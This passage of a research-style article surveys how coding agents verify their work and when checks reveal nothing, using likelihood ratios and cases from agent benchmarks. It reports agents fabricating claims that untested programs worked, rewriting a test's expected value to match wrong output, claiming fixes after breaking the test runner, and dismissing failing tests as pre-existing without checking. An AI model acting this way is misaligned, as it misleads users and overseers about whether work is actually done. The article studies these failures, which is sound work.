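# Perfunctory Verification by Coding and Computer-Use Agents

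## How agents check their work and when a check reveals nothing

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in steps. It issues a command, reads the result, and chooses its next command based on that result. A computer-use agent works the same way through a screen, clicking or typing and then looking at a new screenshot. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs the commands, returns the results, and sets the standing instructions. The transcript is the full record of messages, actions, and results.

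Coding and computer-use agents usually check their work before declaring a task done, by running the program, running some tests, or opening the file they just wrote. Some of these checks would expose a mistake if there were one, but others are perfunctory, meaning their result would be much the same either way. Telling the two apart takes some vocabulary from software testing and a little probability.

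*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reprints a short transcript of an agent, running on the model GLM-5.2, completing a proof in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The agent is given a file with an unfinished proof that n + m = m + n, with placeholders for two steps. It must fill them in, compile the file with the command `coqc`, and leave the compiled version in the folder. It first overwrites the file with a full proof, which is its candidate, or first complete attempt at the task. It then runs the compiler and lists the folder. The compiler stops at line 13, unable to match two expressions, and the listing shows no compiled file. The agent works out that it applied the induction hypothesis in the wrong direction, replaces that step, and compiles again. This time the output reads `exit=0`, the compiled file is there, and the agent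 stops.

Luo and colleagues also replayed the session up to the first candidate and ran the benchmark's own grader on that candidate. The grader rejected it and accepted the final version, so the agent's check agreed with the grader both times. They agreed because the task asked for a working proof, and `coqc` fails when the proof is broken.

### Tests, exit codes and graders

Few tasks come with a tool like that. The compiler for an ordinary programming language accepts any program that obeys the language's rules, even if it computes the wrong thing, so programmers write tests. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, usually with an assertion, a statement that stops the program with an error if a condition is false.

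Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, give a small example. An agent has to repair a routine that formats dates, and the fault lies in how the routine handles locales, the settings for language and region. Suppose it prints English month names for everybody. Here are two assertions an agent might write after its repair:

```python
text = format_date(date(2026, 3, 5), locale="de")
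assert isinstance(text, str)     # the output is a piece of text
assert text == "5. März 2026"    # the output is the right German date
```

The first check, which is the one in Xu and Wu's example, passes if the routine returns text. It passes on the repaired routine, but it would also have passed on the broken one, which returned "March 5, 2026". Only the second check depends on the locale.

When a program ends, it returns a number called the exit code, and by convention zero means success. A failed assertion normally produces a nonzero code, and the harness passes the code back to the model along with any printed output. Some harnesses also use the exit code to decide whether to accept a submission. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) built a minimal harness that offers the model two actions, running Python code and submitting. It accepts a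 submission only if the agent has run code and the latest run returned zero, a condition that a script printing "hello" would meet.

A nonzero exit code is also ambiguous. *SWT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for machine-written tests, counts a test as failed if its run throws any error, even one caused by a mistake in the test itself. A nonzero code can also mean that no test ran. In one case from *SWE-Factory* (2025), a pipeline that turns reported software problems into training tasks, a missing import crashed the test framework while it was still collecting tests. After the developers' repair, all 21 tests ran and passed. The exit codes therefore changed from failing to passing, although no test had run the first time. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, records such a result as "unknown" rather than as a pass or a failure. In one of Gao's sessions, an agent working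 on Django, a web framework, put an undefined name into the function that launches the tests. Neither of the two requested test suites reached its target, but the agent still claimed a fix.

Self-tests are tests that an agent picks or writes and then runs itself, but its grade usually depends on other tests. In SWE-bench, the best-known family of benchmarks for repair agents, the agent receives a description of a problem and a copy of the code. The grader then runs tests that the project's developers wrote and the agent never saw. *StatePortal* (2026) defines two types of these hidden tests by running each test on the code before and after the developers' own fix. A fail-to-pass test fails before the fix and passes after it, so it checks for the change the repair should make. A pass-to-pass test passes both times, so it helps catch repairs that break something else. Labeling a test requires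 both versions of the code, because the same test can have different labels for different bugs. In the date example, the German assertion is fail-to-pass and the text assertion is pass-to-pass, but if the bug had made the routine return nothing, both would be fail-to-pass.

### Defining a perfunctory check

Write P(pass | work right) for the probability that a check passes when the work is right, and P(pass | work wrong) for the probability that it passes when the work contains the failure that matters. A check is perfunctory when these two numbers are about equal. Their ratio, P(pass | work right) divided by P(pass | work wrong), is the likelihood ratio of a pass, and it fixes how far a pass should move anyone's opinion:

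odds that the work is right, after a pass = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. The rule is the odds form of Bayes' theorem, which doctors use to interpret diagnostic tests. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) gives an example in which a high blood-sugar reading is twelve times as likely in a person with diabetes as in a healthy person, so it raises the probability of diabetes from 10% to 57%.

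Suppose an agent produces 1,000 candidates, of which 600 are right and 400 are wrong, and there are two possible checks. Check A passes 90% of the right candidates and 20% of the wrong ones. Check B passes 98% of each.

| | Right work that passes | Wrong work that passes | All passes | Share of passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check A | 540 | 80 | 620 | 87% |
| Check B | 588 | 392 | 980 | 60% |

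Calculating with odds gives the same answer. Before any check, the odds that a candidate is right are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A pass on check A has a likelihood ratio of 90/20 = 4.5, which raises the odds to 6.75 and the probability to 87%. A pass on check B has a ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 60%. A failure on B is equally uninformative, because B fails 12 right candidates and 8 wrong ones, and 12 out of 20 is also 60%. Yet B looks better than A on a list of completed checks because it passes more candidates.

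*ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops nearly the same idea for picking the best of many candidate programs using many machine-written tests, any of which may be faulty. It defines a test's discriminative power as P(pass | work right) minus P(pass | work wrong), whereas the likelihood ratio divides the two. A test is informative if the difference is positive, uninformative if it is zero, and misleading if it is negative, meaning that wrong programs pass more often than right ones. The method discards any test that every candidate passes before ranking starts, because such a test, even if correct, gives no reason to prefer one program to another.

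The same checks are worthless whether we measure them by the difference or the ratio, but the two measures can differ on how much a pass is worth. Suppose one check passes 98% of right work and 90% of wrong work, and another passes 10% and 2%. Both differences are eight points, but a pass on the first check raises our confidence only from 60% to 62%, while a pass on the second raises it to 88%. A failure on the first check lowers our confidence from 60% to 23%, while a failure on the second hardly changes it, because almost all work fails that check. So a check like the first provides strong evidence in the rare cases when it fails, but an agent that stops when it passes has gained little evidence that its work is right.

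*CVeDRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write tests, derives the probabilities that right and wrong code pass a test from two properties of the test: the chance p that its expected answer is correct, and its coverage r, the share of the program it runs. Right code passes with probability p. Wrong code passes with probability 1 − pr, because the test catches it only if the expected answer is correct and the test runs the faulty part. A pass therefore counts in favour of the code only if p > 1 − pr, or equivalently p > 1/(1 + r). If p is 0.9 and coverage is 0.8, wrong code passes 28% of the time and the ratio of the two probabilities is about 3.2. If coverage drops to 0.1, wrong code passes 91% of the time and the ratio falls to about 1, so a pass reveals almost nothing about the code, even though the expected answer is very probably correct. The model is crude because it treats everything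 wrong with a program as one fault, but it shows that a test with a correct expected answer can still be uninformative.

"About equal" has no exact cutoff. A check with a ratio of 1.1 raises a probability of 60% to 62%, and it could be called either perfunctory or just very weak. The choice of label matters little as long as the ratio is known.

### Which failure?

A check has no likelihood ratio until someone specifies the failure it is meant to detect, which the definition calls "the failure that matters". For example, a build, the step that compiles a program and puts its parts together, is an excellent check for a missing bracket or a call to a function that does not exist, because code with either fault does not compile. The same build is a perfunctory check for a wrong formula, because it passes whether the formula is right or wrong.

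*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that revealed nothing, found among real conversations between developers and agents. The task was to replace text fields on a web page with a drop-down list of domains. The agent changed one form and the code behind it, ran a build, which passed, and reported "All changes are in place". But the page had separate controls for adding and editing entries, and these still used text fields. The build could not reveal the omission because it would pass whether or not those fields had been replaced.

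Even a proof checker has this limit. In the Coq task, the file included the statement to prove, so an accepted proof left little unverified. Acceptance means less when a model writes both the specification and the proof. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) treats a return code of zero from the verifier as a necessary condition, but the weakest of three, because the proof may establish very little. Its example is a predicate (a named condition for the program to meet) defined only as "true", which every program meets.

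An experiment can show whether a check responds to a given bug. Xu and Wu record each check that an agent runs after its first edit, separate the test files from the agent's changes to the program, and rerun the check on three versions of the code: the original with the bug, the agent's candidate, and the developers' fix. A check that fails on the buggy version and passes on the other two discriminates the bug. They call a check regression-only if it passes on all three, since it gives evidence that the candidate broke nothing but not that it repaired anything. The date test that checks only for text is an example. A misleading check passes on the buggy version and the candidate but fails on the developers' fix. A candidate-specific check passes only on the candidate, because it depends on some detail of the agent's implementation.

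This replay estimates P(pass | work wrong) from a single piece of wrong work, the original bug, but the candidate may be wrong in a different way. Gao describes a case from Django where this happened. A wrapper around an output stream did not pass on explicit requests to flush, that is, to send out any text still waiting in memory. Agents running on a Qwen model made the wrapper flush after every write, but it still did not pass on explicit requests. The official test writes a line, requests a flush, writes another line, and then asserts that a flush has happened at some point. It fails on the original code and passes on the developers' fix, but it also passes on the Qwen repair because the writes before and after the request cause flushes. Agents running on another model, Devstral, repaired the explicit request properly and got the same pattern of results. The test can therefore detect the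 original bug, but it is perfunctory against a repair that flushes at the wrong moment. A second test, which clears the record of earlier flushes before making the request, separated the two repairs.

Running a whole test suite can also reveal nothing about a defect. *StatePortal* deliberately collects defects that a user could see on the screen, but for which every registered test passes whether or not the defect is present.

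### Neighbouring faults

Several other failures between an agent's last edit and its report of success are easy to confuse with perfunctory checking.

An agent may not check its work at all. Luo and colleagues count something as verification only if the agent actively obtains outside evidence about at least one requirement of the task. Remarking that the code looks correct does not qualify, nor does running the command that declares the task complete. A very narrow check does qualify, as verification of the one property it covers. Hamdi and colleagues describe a mixed case in which GPT-5.6 Luna passed its own tests on a problem about the permanent deformation of metal, then changed the calculation and submitted the new version without running it. The new version gave a negative value for accumulated strain, which cannot be less than zero.

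Fabrication is a false report about a check, which is different from a weak check. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared builders' final reports with their transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both of its trial cases, but it had never run that program, because the delivered file differed from every version it had run. Yang and colleagues describe a check that did take place. An agent rebuilt a plugin and ran a start-up test, which passed in 19 milliseconds with a mock client, a dummy standing in for the real services. The agent then assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung. The agent could have truthfully reported that the test passed, but that result didn't show that the plugin would start with the real services.

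Tampering is harder to distinguish from perfunctory verification, because once an agent has weakened a test so that it can no longer catch errors, running that test is perfunctory. The difference is that in tampering, the agent weakened a check that could have caught some errors. Editing a test file is not in itself a sign of tampering. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, the agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, which was appropriate because the task asked for new tests. A narrower screen looked for assertions removed from existing tests, markers telling the framework to skip a test, and cases where the agent's version of the tests passed but the original failed. It found no skip markers and no cases where only the agent's version passed. An agent can also weaken a test it wrote itself. In one of Hamdi and colleagues' transcripts, Kimi K3 had written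 down the correct expected stress for a metal under load, saw that its program disagreed, and replaced the expected value with a calculation that reproduced the program's wrong answer. The revised tests passed, but the program later failed three of five independent checks.

An agent can also check its work honestly and still get it wrong. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a program stage by stage, contains 239 stages where the work failed the hidden fail-to-pass tests even though the agent's checks exercised every stated criterion, its last self-test passed, and no earlier failed stage interfered. A passing self-test on work that fails the hidden tests is a false green. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused a little over half of these failures, and a missed case or an incomplete implementation caused another quarter. Some of the checks may have been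 poor, but a false green does not prove it, since even a good check like Check A in the table passes 80 wrong candidates in every 1,000.

I think most testers would agree that the failure a check is meant to catch should be settled from the request, before looking at the outcome. Otherwise, we can always describe the failure so narrowly that the check was bound to miss it. Suppose an agent is asked to repair the handling of locales and tests its date routine in six languages, but the routine turns out to be wrong only in a seventh. If we define the failure as "wrong in the seventh language", the six tests pass whether the work is right or wrong, and a diligent check becomes perfunctory after the fact. If we instead define it from the request, as mishandling locales, the tests have a high likelihood ratio, because most routines with that failure will go wrong in at least one of six languages.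 The tests missed this bug through bad luck. The assertion that the output is text has a ratio of about 1 for the same failure, whether or not the routine turns out to be correct.

### Effort and intent

In everyday English, calling a check "perfunctory" criticizes someone for just going through the motions. The definition used here implies no such criticism and depends only on the two pass rates, partly because anyone with the transcript and the code can measure them by rerunning the check on right and wrong versions. The transcript records what an agent ran and what came back, but not how hard the agent tried. An agent that couldn't think of a better test may leave the same transcript as one that settled for an easy one.

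The effort that goes into a check is a poor guide to the pass rates. Compiling the Coq proof took one short command and settled whether the proof was valid, while a long and careful test suite can be worthless if its expected answers repeat the program's own mistake. Knowing that an agent ran a check is no better a guide. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that in the two agents whose commands could be parsed, the test suite ran before the final message in all 288 steps, so whether it ran cannot distinguish their good work from their bad work.

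A weak check may also reflect a lack of skill. Hamdi and colleagues gave 15 models the same 17 problems in finite element analysis, which engineers use to compute how structures bend and deform, and asked separately for programs and for tests. A test succeeded only if it accepted a reference program and rejected programs with known faults, a pass-or-fail version of the likelihood ratio. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first at writing programs, with 87.1% correct, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 54.1% on the programs but ranked third on the tests. The programs and tests were scored by different rules, so the percentages can't be compared directly, but the rankings can. They suggest that solving a problem and writing a test that catches a wrong solution are partly separate abilities. A weak check is therefore not enough to show that an agent was lazy or deceitful.

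### Three awkward cases

A smoke test runs a program briefly to see whether it starts. Programmers value smoke tests, so the definition of perfunctory verification should not class them as worthless. Suppose that 240 of the 400 wrong programs among the earlier 1,000 candidates crash on starting. A smoke test passes all 600 right candidates and the 160 wrong ones that start, so a pass raises confidence from 60% to 79%, a useful gain for a few seconds' work. Running the test again on the programs that passed leaves confidence at 79%, because every program that was going to crash has already crashed. The test is perfunctory only as a check for the faults in the 160 wrong programs that remain. Relying on a smoke test becomes a problem when it is the agent's last check before stopping and the agent treats a pass as proof that the program's logic is correct.

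A second puzzle arises because agents often have the program print a result for the model to read instead of using an assertion. Xu and Wu class this as an observational probe. Judged by exit code alone, such a check is perfunctory, because the program returns zero whether it prints "March 5, 2026" or the German "5. März 2026". But the check also includes the model's reading of the output. If the model can identify the correct German date and would go back to work on seeing the English one, the check is as good as an assertion at telling the two apart. If the model would carry on whatever appeared, the check reveals nothing. When labelling their transcripts, Luo and colleagues accept that a printed value can expose an error without any error message, and they record the error as exposed even if the agent at first fails to notice it. That is reasonable for a study of what evidence was available,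 but it slightly overstates the check the agent made.

An agent can also go wrong when it reads the result of a check. Gao gave models records of test runs and asked for the facts and then for a verdict. In one condition, a Qwen model got the facts right in 40 of 50 responses but the verdict right in only 32, because in eight responses it stated the facts correctly and still declined to draw the conclusion. How well a printed value works as a check therefore depends on the model reading it, while an assertion at least makes the comparison the same way every time.

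The last case is a set of weak checks that together cover the task. Suppose a job has ten parts and each wrong candidate gets exactly one part wrong, with all ten parts equally likely. A check on a single part passes all right work and 90% of wrong work, so its ratio is 1.11 and a pass raises our confidence only from 60% to 62.5%. Ten such checks, one for each part, catch every wrong candidate, so if all ten pass, the work is right. Ten checks on the same part would still leave confidence at 62.5%. Ten statistically independent checks, each with a 10% chance of catching any given fault, would raise it to about 81% if all passed.

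The number of passes means little until one knows how the checks overlap. Safety engineers have the same worry about long runs without failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists some reasons why such a run might not show that the software is reliable: all the inputs may have been easy, the procedure that generates them may never reach the region where the software fails, or the part of the test that should recognise a failure may be broken. In any of these cases, further passes add little evidence of reliability.

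The assessment should therefore cover all the checks an agent had when it stopped. Xu and Wu classify a session as "evidence-inadequate closure" if the agent submitted a repair, at least one of its checks had passed and could be replayed on the other versions of the code, and every such check also passed on the code with the original bug. A session in this category may contain dozens of regression-only passes, but one replayable check that passed for the agent and fails on the buggy code would exclude it.

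## Running tests that do not bear on the change

A test that passed before an agent edited the code will usually pass afterwards too, whether or not the agent did what the user asked. The test passed on the original code, which had the bug or lacked the feature, so it does not detect either problem. A pass after the edit therefore shows only that the edit did not break anything the test covers.

*Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026), a case study of one developer's system for running coding agents, describes a medical form that mishandled certain Unicode text yet passed all ten of its existing tests. The repaired version passed twelve new tests, but the defective version also passed ten of those, and only two of the 22 tests distinguished the versions.

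Passing the other twenty tests is weak evidence of a repair, because a botched edit is more likely than a sound one to break something nearby. If 1% of sound edits and 5% of botched ones break a behaviour that the tests cover, a pass is 99/95, or about 1.04, times as likely after a sound edit as after a botched one.

Agents often run tests that pass whether or not the bug is fixed. When Xu and Wu replayed 2,548 passing checks by agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,141 passed on the original buggy code as well as on the agent's version and the developers' fix. They included only cases in which the agent ran an existing test without writing one, because the choice of test determines what a pass can show.

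### Unrelated files and existing suites

The simplest form is running a test file unrelated to the edited code. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue et al., 2026) examined the first passing self-test in 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench tasks and graded the code as it stood at that moment.

| What the agent ran | Share of runs | Code correct at that point |
|---|---|---|
| The test file that the hidden tests belong to | 52% | 72% |
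| Other tests in the repository | 21% | 60% |
| Only a script of its own | 5% | 60% |
| Could not be classified | 22% | 70% |

The share of correct patches is 12 percentage points higher when the agent chooses the right test file. Some of that difference may come from the tasks, because a bug in an obvious place is probably easier both to test and to fix. Even with the right file, 28% of the patches are wrong. One likely reason is that the agent's copy of the file normally lacks the developers' new tests, so the agent runs only the old ones unless it adds some. Yang, Xue and colleagues also tried a stopping rule that counted a pass only if the test's name matched an edited file. It ended fewer runs early and did not raise the share of correct patches.

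When an agent adds a new feature, none of the existing tests check it. One task in *FeatureArc* asks for a function called `app.runAndWait()`, which starts a run and waits for it to finish. Tests written before the request can't call a function that did not exist, so the old suite passes whether the agent writes the function correctly, writes it badly, or forgets it. In 236 of the 1,304 stages whose new behaviour failed the hidden tests, those tests did not compile, and the agent was responsible in 228 of these. Most of the 228 were mismatches such as a missing name or a wrong parameter type. About 44% of the missing names appear in the specification that the agent had just received, so a single line calling the function by its specified name would have exposed them.

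A script can also miss the change by running a stand-in for the changed code. Gao searched 2,283 submissions for scripts that simulate the code under repair instead of running it, and confirmed five. Each script passed on the original code, the agent's version and the developers' fix, while direct checks of the real behaviour passed only on the developers' fix. In two of the five sessions, the agent submitted voluntarily after its simulation succeeded. One of the other scripts imported the real Django but still missed the change, because it supplied a ready-made result where the faulty query code should have run.

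### Runs that execute no tests

Agents often run a few tests by name, and a misspelled name or a wrong folder can select none. When this happens, Rust's `cargo test` prints `test result: ok. 0 passed`, and Go's test command prints `ok` with the note `[no tests to run]`. Both exit with code 0. Python's pytest exits with code 5 when it finds no tests, as has the built-in `unittest` since version 3.12. An agent that looks for the word "ok" or for an absence of failures will mistake the Rust and Go results for passes.

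The same error is easy to build into software. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate, an automatic step that blocks faulty versions, which approved builds for about two weeks without running all its checks. One database was not ready when the gate ran, so every check that needed it ended in an error. The gate dropped those checks, counted the violations among the rest, and passed the build if there were none. On the recorded run, one part of the gate executed none of its two checks and another executed six of eight. The only outward sign of trouble was how quickly the run finished, in 48 seconds.

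Jeon's repair compares the number of completed checks with the number the definitions require, and adds a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. Six of the eleven tests for the new rule failed when run against the old one. Jeon's case did not involve an agent, but an agent that reads "0 failed" as success applies the old rule.

Benchmark builders guard against the same mistake. *RepoClean* (2026), which evaluates agents on removing obsolete code, counts a test file as passing only if at least one test in it passes and none fails, and excludes files whose tests were all skipped. *EnvPilot* (2026), a system that prepares software environments, treats a run as failed if the test runner finds no tests, crashes, or stops before printing a summary. It accepts a run with ordinary test failures because they show that the environment works, even if the code does not.

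### Builds and linters

A linter, which scans source code for suspicious patterns without running it, reveals even less about a program's behaviour than a build does. Both normally pass on the code before it is changed, since most bugs users report are in programs that compile.

For some purposes, these tools are at least as useful as tests. Holloran (2026), in *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact*, recounts five months of running coding agents on web applications. One import worked in development and in the test tool, because both read the source files directly, but it broke in the production build, which rearranges them. Linting and tests passed, and only a real build caught the fault. In another project, an agent reported that linting and the full test suite had passed, but the project's server then rejected a value of the wrong type. The tests had missed the error because the test tool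 strips type declarations without checking them. Holloran's agents were mostly honest about what they had run, but those checks could not detect the fault at hand. The remedy was to have the agents run exactly the commands that the server runs.

### Edits that stop the test runner

In some projects, the test runner depends on the code that the agent is editing, so an edit can keep the tests from starting. Gao observed this in two projects during a study of 118 repair sessions on 31 tasks, with agents running on Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2.

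Four agents working on the same Django issue broke `call_command`, a function the test runner uses before it reaches any test. One of them was the agent that introduced an undefined name and still claimed a fix. To see how the tests would have turned out without the crash, Gao used the original function during start-up and restored each agent's version just before the tests began. Both requested tests then ran and failed for all four repairs. This method can miss faults that affect only start-up. Gao created a version with such a fault, and it passed its test under the substitution even though it could never have started on its own.

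The other case concerns pytest, which uses its own code to run its own tests. A Qwen agent was supposed to correct the mode that a file object reports. While editing, it deleted the return value of a neighbouring function, pytest crashed on starting, and none of the four selected tests ran. Gao undid the parts of the edit one at a time:

| Version of pytest | Requested test | Three regression tests |
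|---|---|---|
| Original | fails | pass |
| Developers' fix | passes | pass |
| Agent's edit | does not start | do not start |
| Agent's edit, return value restored | fails | pass |
| Agent's edit, only the mode restored | does not start | do not start |

The fourth row shows that the original bug was still there behind the crash, and that three old tests passed even though the repair had failed. A crash at least leaves an error message, while an irrelevant test that passes leaves none. This agent did not claim success, and four of the five sessions across the two projects ended without such a claim.

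### The flush test, line by line

In Gao's flush example from the previous section, a test written for the requested change fails before it and passes after it, but still accepts a repair that leaves the requested operation broken. The bug is in Django's management commands, which are programs for administering a website.

Django's management commands print through a wrapper around the real output stream. An earlier report on Django's bug tracker found that the wrapper inherited a `flush()` that did nothing. Riccardi's report, *flush() on self.stdout/stderr management commands doesn't work*, describes how the screen shows only "Running migrations:" during a long database migration until the work is over.

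The official test, as it stands in Debian's copy of Django's test file, comes to five lines:

```python
out = StringIO()                                         # 1
with mock.patch.object(out, "flush") as mocked_flush:    # 2
    management.call_command("outputwrapper", stdout=out) # 3
self.assertIn("Working...", out.getvalue())              # 4
self.assertIs(mocked_flush.called, True)                 # 5
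```

Line 1 creates an in-memory output stream. Line 2 replaces that stream's `flush` with a mock, which only records calls. Line 3 runs a small command with this stream as its output. The command writes "Working...", calls `flush()` on the wrapper, and writes "OK".

Line 4 asserts that "Working..." reached the stream. Writing was never broken, so this assertion passes on the buggy code and checks only for regressions. Only line 5 tests for the bug. It asserts that the real stream's `flush` was called at least once, regardless of what called it or when.

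On the original code, the wrapper's `flush()` never reaches the stream, so the record is empty and line 5 fails. The developers' fix forwards the call, and line 5 passes. The Qwen repair leaves the wrapper's `flush()` unchanged and adds a flush to the end of every write. Line 5 passes again because the record now contains two calls, but these come from writing "Working..." and "OK", not from the wrapper's `flush()`.

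Gao tried two more checks. One clears the record after the first write and then calls `flush()`. The other gives the wrapper an output object that can write but has no `flush` method, a kind of object Django had always accepted.

| Version | Official test | `flush()` with a cleared record | Output object without `flush` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | fails | fails | works |
| Developers' fix | passes | passes | works |
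| Qwen repair | passes | fails | crashes |
| Devstral repair | passes | passes | works |

After the Qwen repair, `flush()` still does nothing, although the report asks for a working one. One defense is that if every write flushes, Riccardi's screen would probably show each migration as it starts, which is what the user wanted. The crash in the last column is harder to excuse because it breaks something that used to work.

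The test turned out to be even looser. When Gao deleted the call to `flush()` from the small command, the developers' fix still passed, because Python closes the wrapper when disposing of it at the end, and closing it triggers a flush. The test failed on the correct fix only when Gao bypassed the wrapper's writes, removed the explicit call and kept the wrapper alive. So line 5 can pass because of a write, an explicit flush or Python closing the wrapper, and a true-or-false record doesn't show which.

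Earlier events can make a check unreliable in other programs too. An old version of zstd, a compression library, requested four bytes of memory the first time it decoded an empty frame, in a mode where it should request none. After a warm-up it requested none, so a test that decodes something else first would pass on the faulty version.

Gao chose these tasks because they seemed likely to show such dependencies, so the study cannot tell us how often they occur.

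### What regression suites are for

Old tests are still worth running, because users care whether a repair caused damage as well as whether it works. Passing them is weak evidence that the repair works but good evidence that it did no damage in the places they cover.

On two of Gao's tasks, running more of the old tests would have exposed damage that the agents missed. A Qwen agent fixed how Django sorts records by their inherited keys, but it also deleted a line that let related records be sorted by their own rule. All six of its final checks passed, but they did not include Django's unchanged tests for that rule, which fail on the new code. On a pytest issue, agents on both models changed `recwarn.pop()`, which retrieves a recorded warning, to accept only an exact category match, so a request for warnings in general no longer found a more specific one. Two visible tests passed, but broader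 existing tests failed.

In some settings, agents often break behaviour that used to work. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a compiler for numerical programs, found that between 44.1% and 65.4% of each agent's failures broke a previously passing test. In 19 of Codex 5.5's failures, every test it had added passed and only an old test broke, so the new tests were a perfunctory check and the existing suite was needed to detect the problem. In *FeatureArc*, only 3.3% of the runs that delivered a working feature broke older behaviour, so a pass on the old suite was less informative there.

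The choice of which existing tests to run also matters. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) mapped the dependencies between a project's code and its tests and told agents which tests an edit might affect. The rate of regressions fell from 6.08% to 1.82%. Telling agents to write tests first, without giving them the map, raised it to 9.94%. The experiment used two open-weight models on 100 and 25 tasks, so the exact figures may not carry over to stronger agents. The direction of the effect makes sense, though, because the map lets an agent run the tests its edit might break.

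### Final checks in *FeatureArc*

*FeatureArc* examines how agents finish their work on a larger scale. It has 73 tasks with 263 stages, from 53 repositories in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. Each task follows one feature through two to ten stages taken from the project's history. The agent builds an initial version in the first stage, then extends its own code in each later one. It works in a single continuous session and receives one specification at a time. After each stage, hidden tests check both the new behaviour and the old, but the agent never learns the results and nobody undoes failed work. Ten agents attempted every task, for a total of 2,630 stages.

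Three language models then read the transcripts and labelled the strongest check the agent ran in each stage: relevant tests, unrelated tests, a manual check of behaviour, a build only, no check, or no activity. They also recorded whether the last test command passed, failed, found no tests, never ran, or gave an unclear result. Majority vote decided each label. One of the researchers labelled a sample of 180 stages without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with them on 175 of the final checks and on 163 of the 179 last test results that could be compared.

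In *FeatureArc*, agents ended 73.8% of stages on a passing self-test. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages and 45.2% of stages that ended on a failing self-test. A passing self-test therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Hard stages might produce both more failing self-tests and more wrong code, so the paper also compares agents on the same stage of the same task. Across 161 such groups, the pass rate was 52.9% after a passing self-test and 47.9% after a failing one.

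The gap varies between agents. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the ten, whether the final self-test passed made almost no difference (68.6% against 68.1%). For Tencent's Hunyuan 4 Preview, the figures were 52.6% and 41.3%. Kimi K3's work was slightly better after a failing self-test than after a passing one.

Irrelevant tests cannot account for all of these failures. *FeatureArc* does not break down the hidden results by type of final check, but it records what the checks exercised. They touched every stated criterion in 68.4% of stages, and only 54.9% of those stages passed. When they touched only some of the criteria, 42.1% passed. Checking what was requested therefore seems to help, by about as much as Yang, Xue and colleagues found for choosing the right file.

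One cause of irrelevant testing is specific to work done in stages. A later stage often fails because of a mistake in an earlier one, but agents' self-tests seldom cover the earlier work. After a failed stage, agents ended the next one on a passing self-test 713 times, but only 24.5% of those later stages passed. A test of the latest extension is relevant to the latest request but may not run the earlier code that contains the defect.

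### Calling a failure pre-existing

Agents also often dismiss failing tests without checking whether their own changes caused the failure. In *FeatureArc*, 367 stages ended with a failing self-test, and in 321 of them (87.5%) the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or already existed. Agents could have checked this by running the same test on the code as it stood at the start of the stage, but they did so in only 23 of the 321 stages. Hunyuan 4 Preview made the claim in 44 of its 46 failing stages and checked it in five of those 44.

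The excuse is often plausible. Real projects contain broken tests, and the isolated containers agents work in cause more failures. When Yang, Xue and colleagues built environments for seven projects, even the developers' own fixes failed the hidden tests on 28 of 106 tasks, mostly because tests of a networking library needed the internet. In *FeatureArc*, 45.2% of the runs that ended with a failing self-test still passed the hidden tests, which also suggests that many of the excuses were true. It doesn't prove it, because the figure counts only tests of the new behaviour, and the failing self-test may have revealed damage to existing behaviour.

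The habit is perfunctory because the test result no longer affects the decision to submit. An agent might submit when the test passes, and also submit when it fails because it always attributes failures to something other than its own work. This can happen even when the test itself is excellent.

Running the same tests without the change, the missing comparison, takes little effort but carries some risk. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of gaps in agents' reports, describes an agent that tried this on a pytest task. The agent saved copies of its edited files and restored the originals, but the shell then stopped on an undefined variable before any test ran. This left the project without the agent's changes and the output empty. The agent put its changes back, corrected the command, and got a real result on the second attempt. It would have been wrong to read the empty output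 as "no failures before my change", because no test had run.

An agent has to compare results test by test, including the reason for each failure, rather than compare only the totals. In another episode from *Beyond the Agent Harness*, a suite gave 7 failures, 12 errors and 4 skipped tests in an outside environment, the same counts recorded for the starting code. The counts would match if the change did no harm, but also if it fixed one test and broke another.

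A failing test can be the agent's responsibility even if it failed for the same reason at the start. If the test exercises the behaviour that the user wants changed, it was supposed to fail at the start and pass at the end, so the agent is still responsible if it fails at the end. In *FeatureArc*, every stage after the first starts from the agent's own code, so a failure that predates the stage can also be the agent's fault.

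Test failures that agents leave unfixed can count against them in grading. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which also gives agents a series of requests, examined 300 misses. In at least 43 of them, the agent's own test output had included the name of a test that later failed in grading, and that test was still failing when the agent last mentioned it.

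## Confirming that a file or a phrase is present

Agents also check their work without running it. They list a folder to see that a file is there, print its first few lines, or search it for a phrase. Luo and colleagues count such inspections as verification.

*ReCreate* (2026) describes a system that builds agents from the experience of earlier runs, and gives a typical sequence of checks. After writing `solution.py`, an agent lists the file, which is 402 bytes long, and prints the first three lines, which start with `def solve(nums):`. It then compiles the file and gets no output, so the syntax is valid. It then calls `solve([1, 2])` and gets 3.

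Only the last step depends on what the function computes, and it is weak evidence that the function is correct, because 3 is both the sum of the list and its largest number plus one. *ReCreate* objects to the number of turns the agent spent and suggests a single tool that runs all the checks at once, which would save time but produce the same evidence.

Suppose the file were a table of customers instead, called `report.csv`:

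| Command | What it establishes | Failures it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `ls -lh report.csv` | A file of that name exists, with a certain size and date | Wrong contents, or an old copy from an earlier run |
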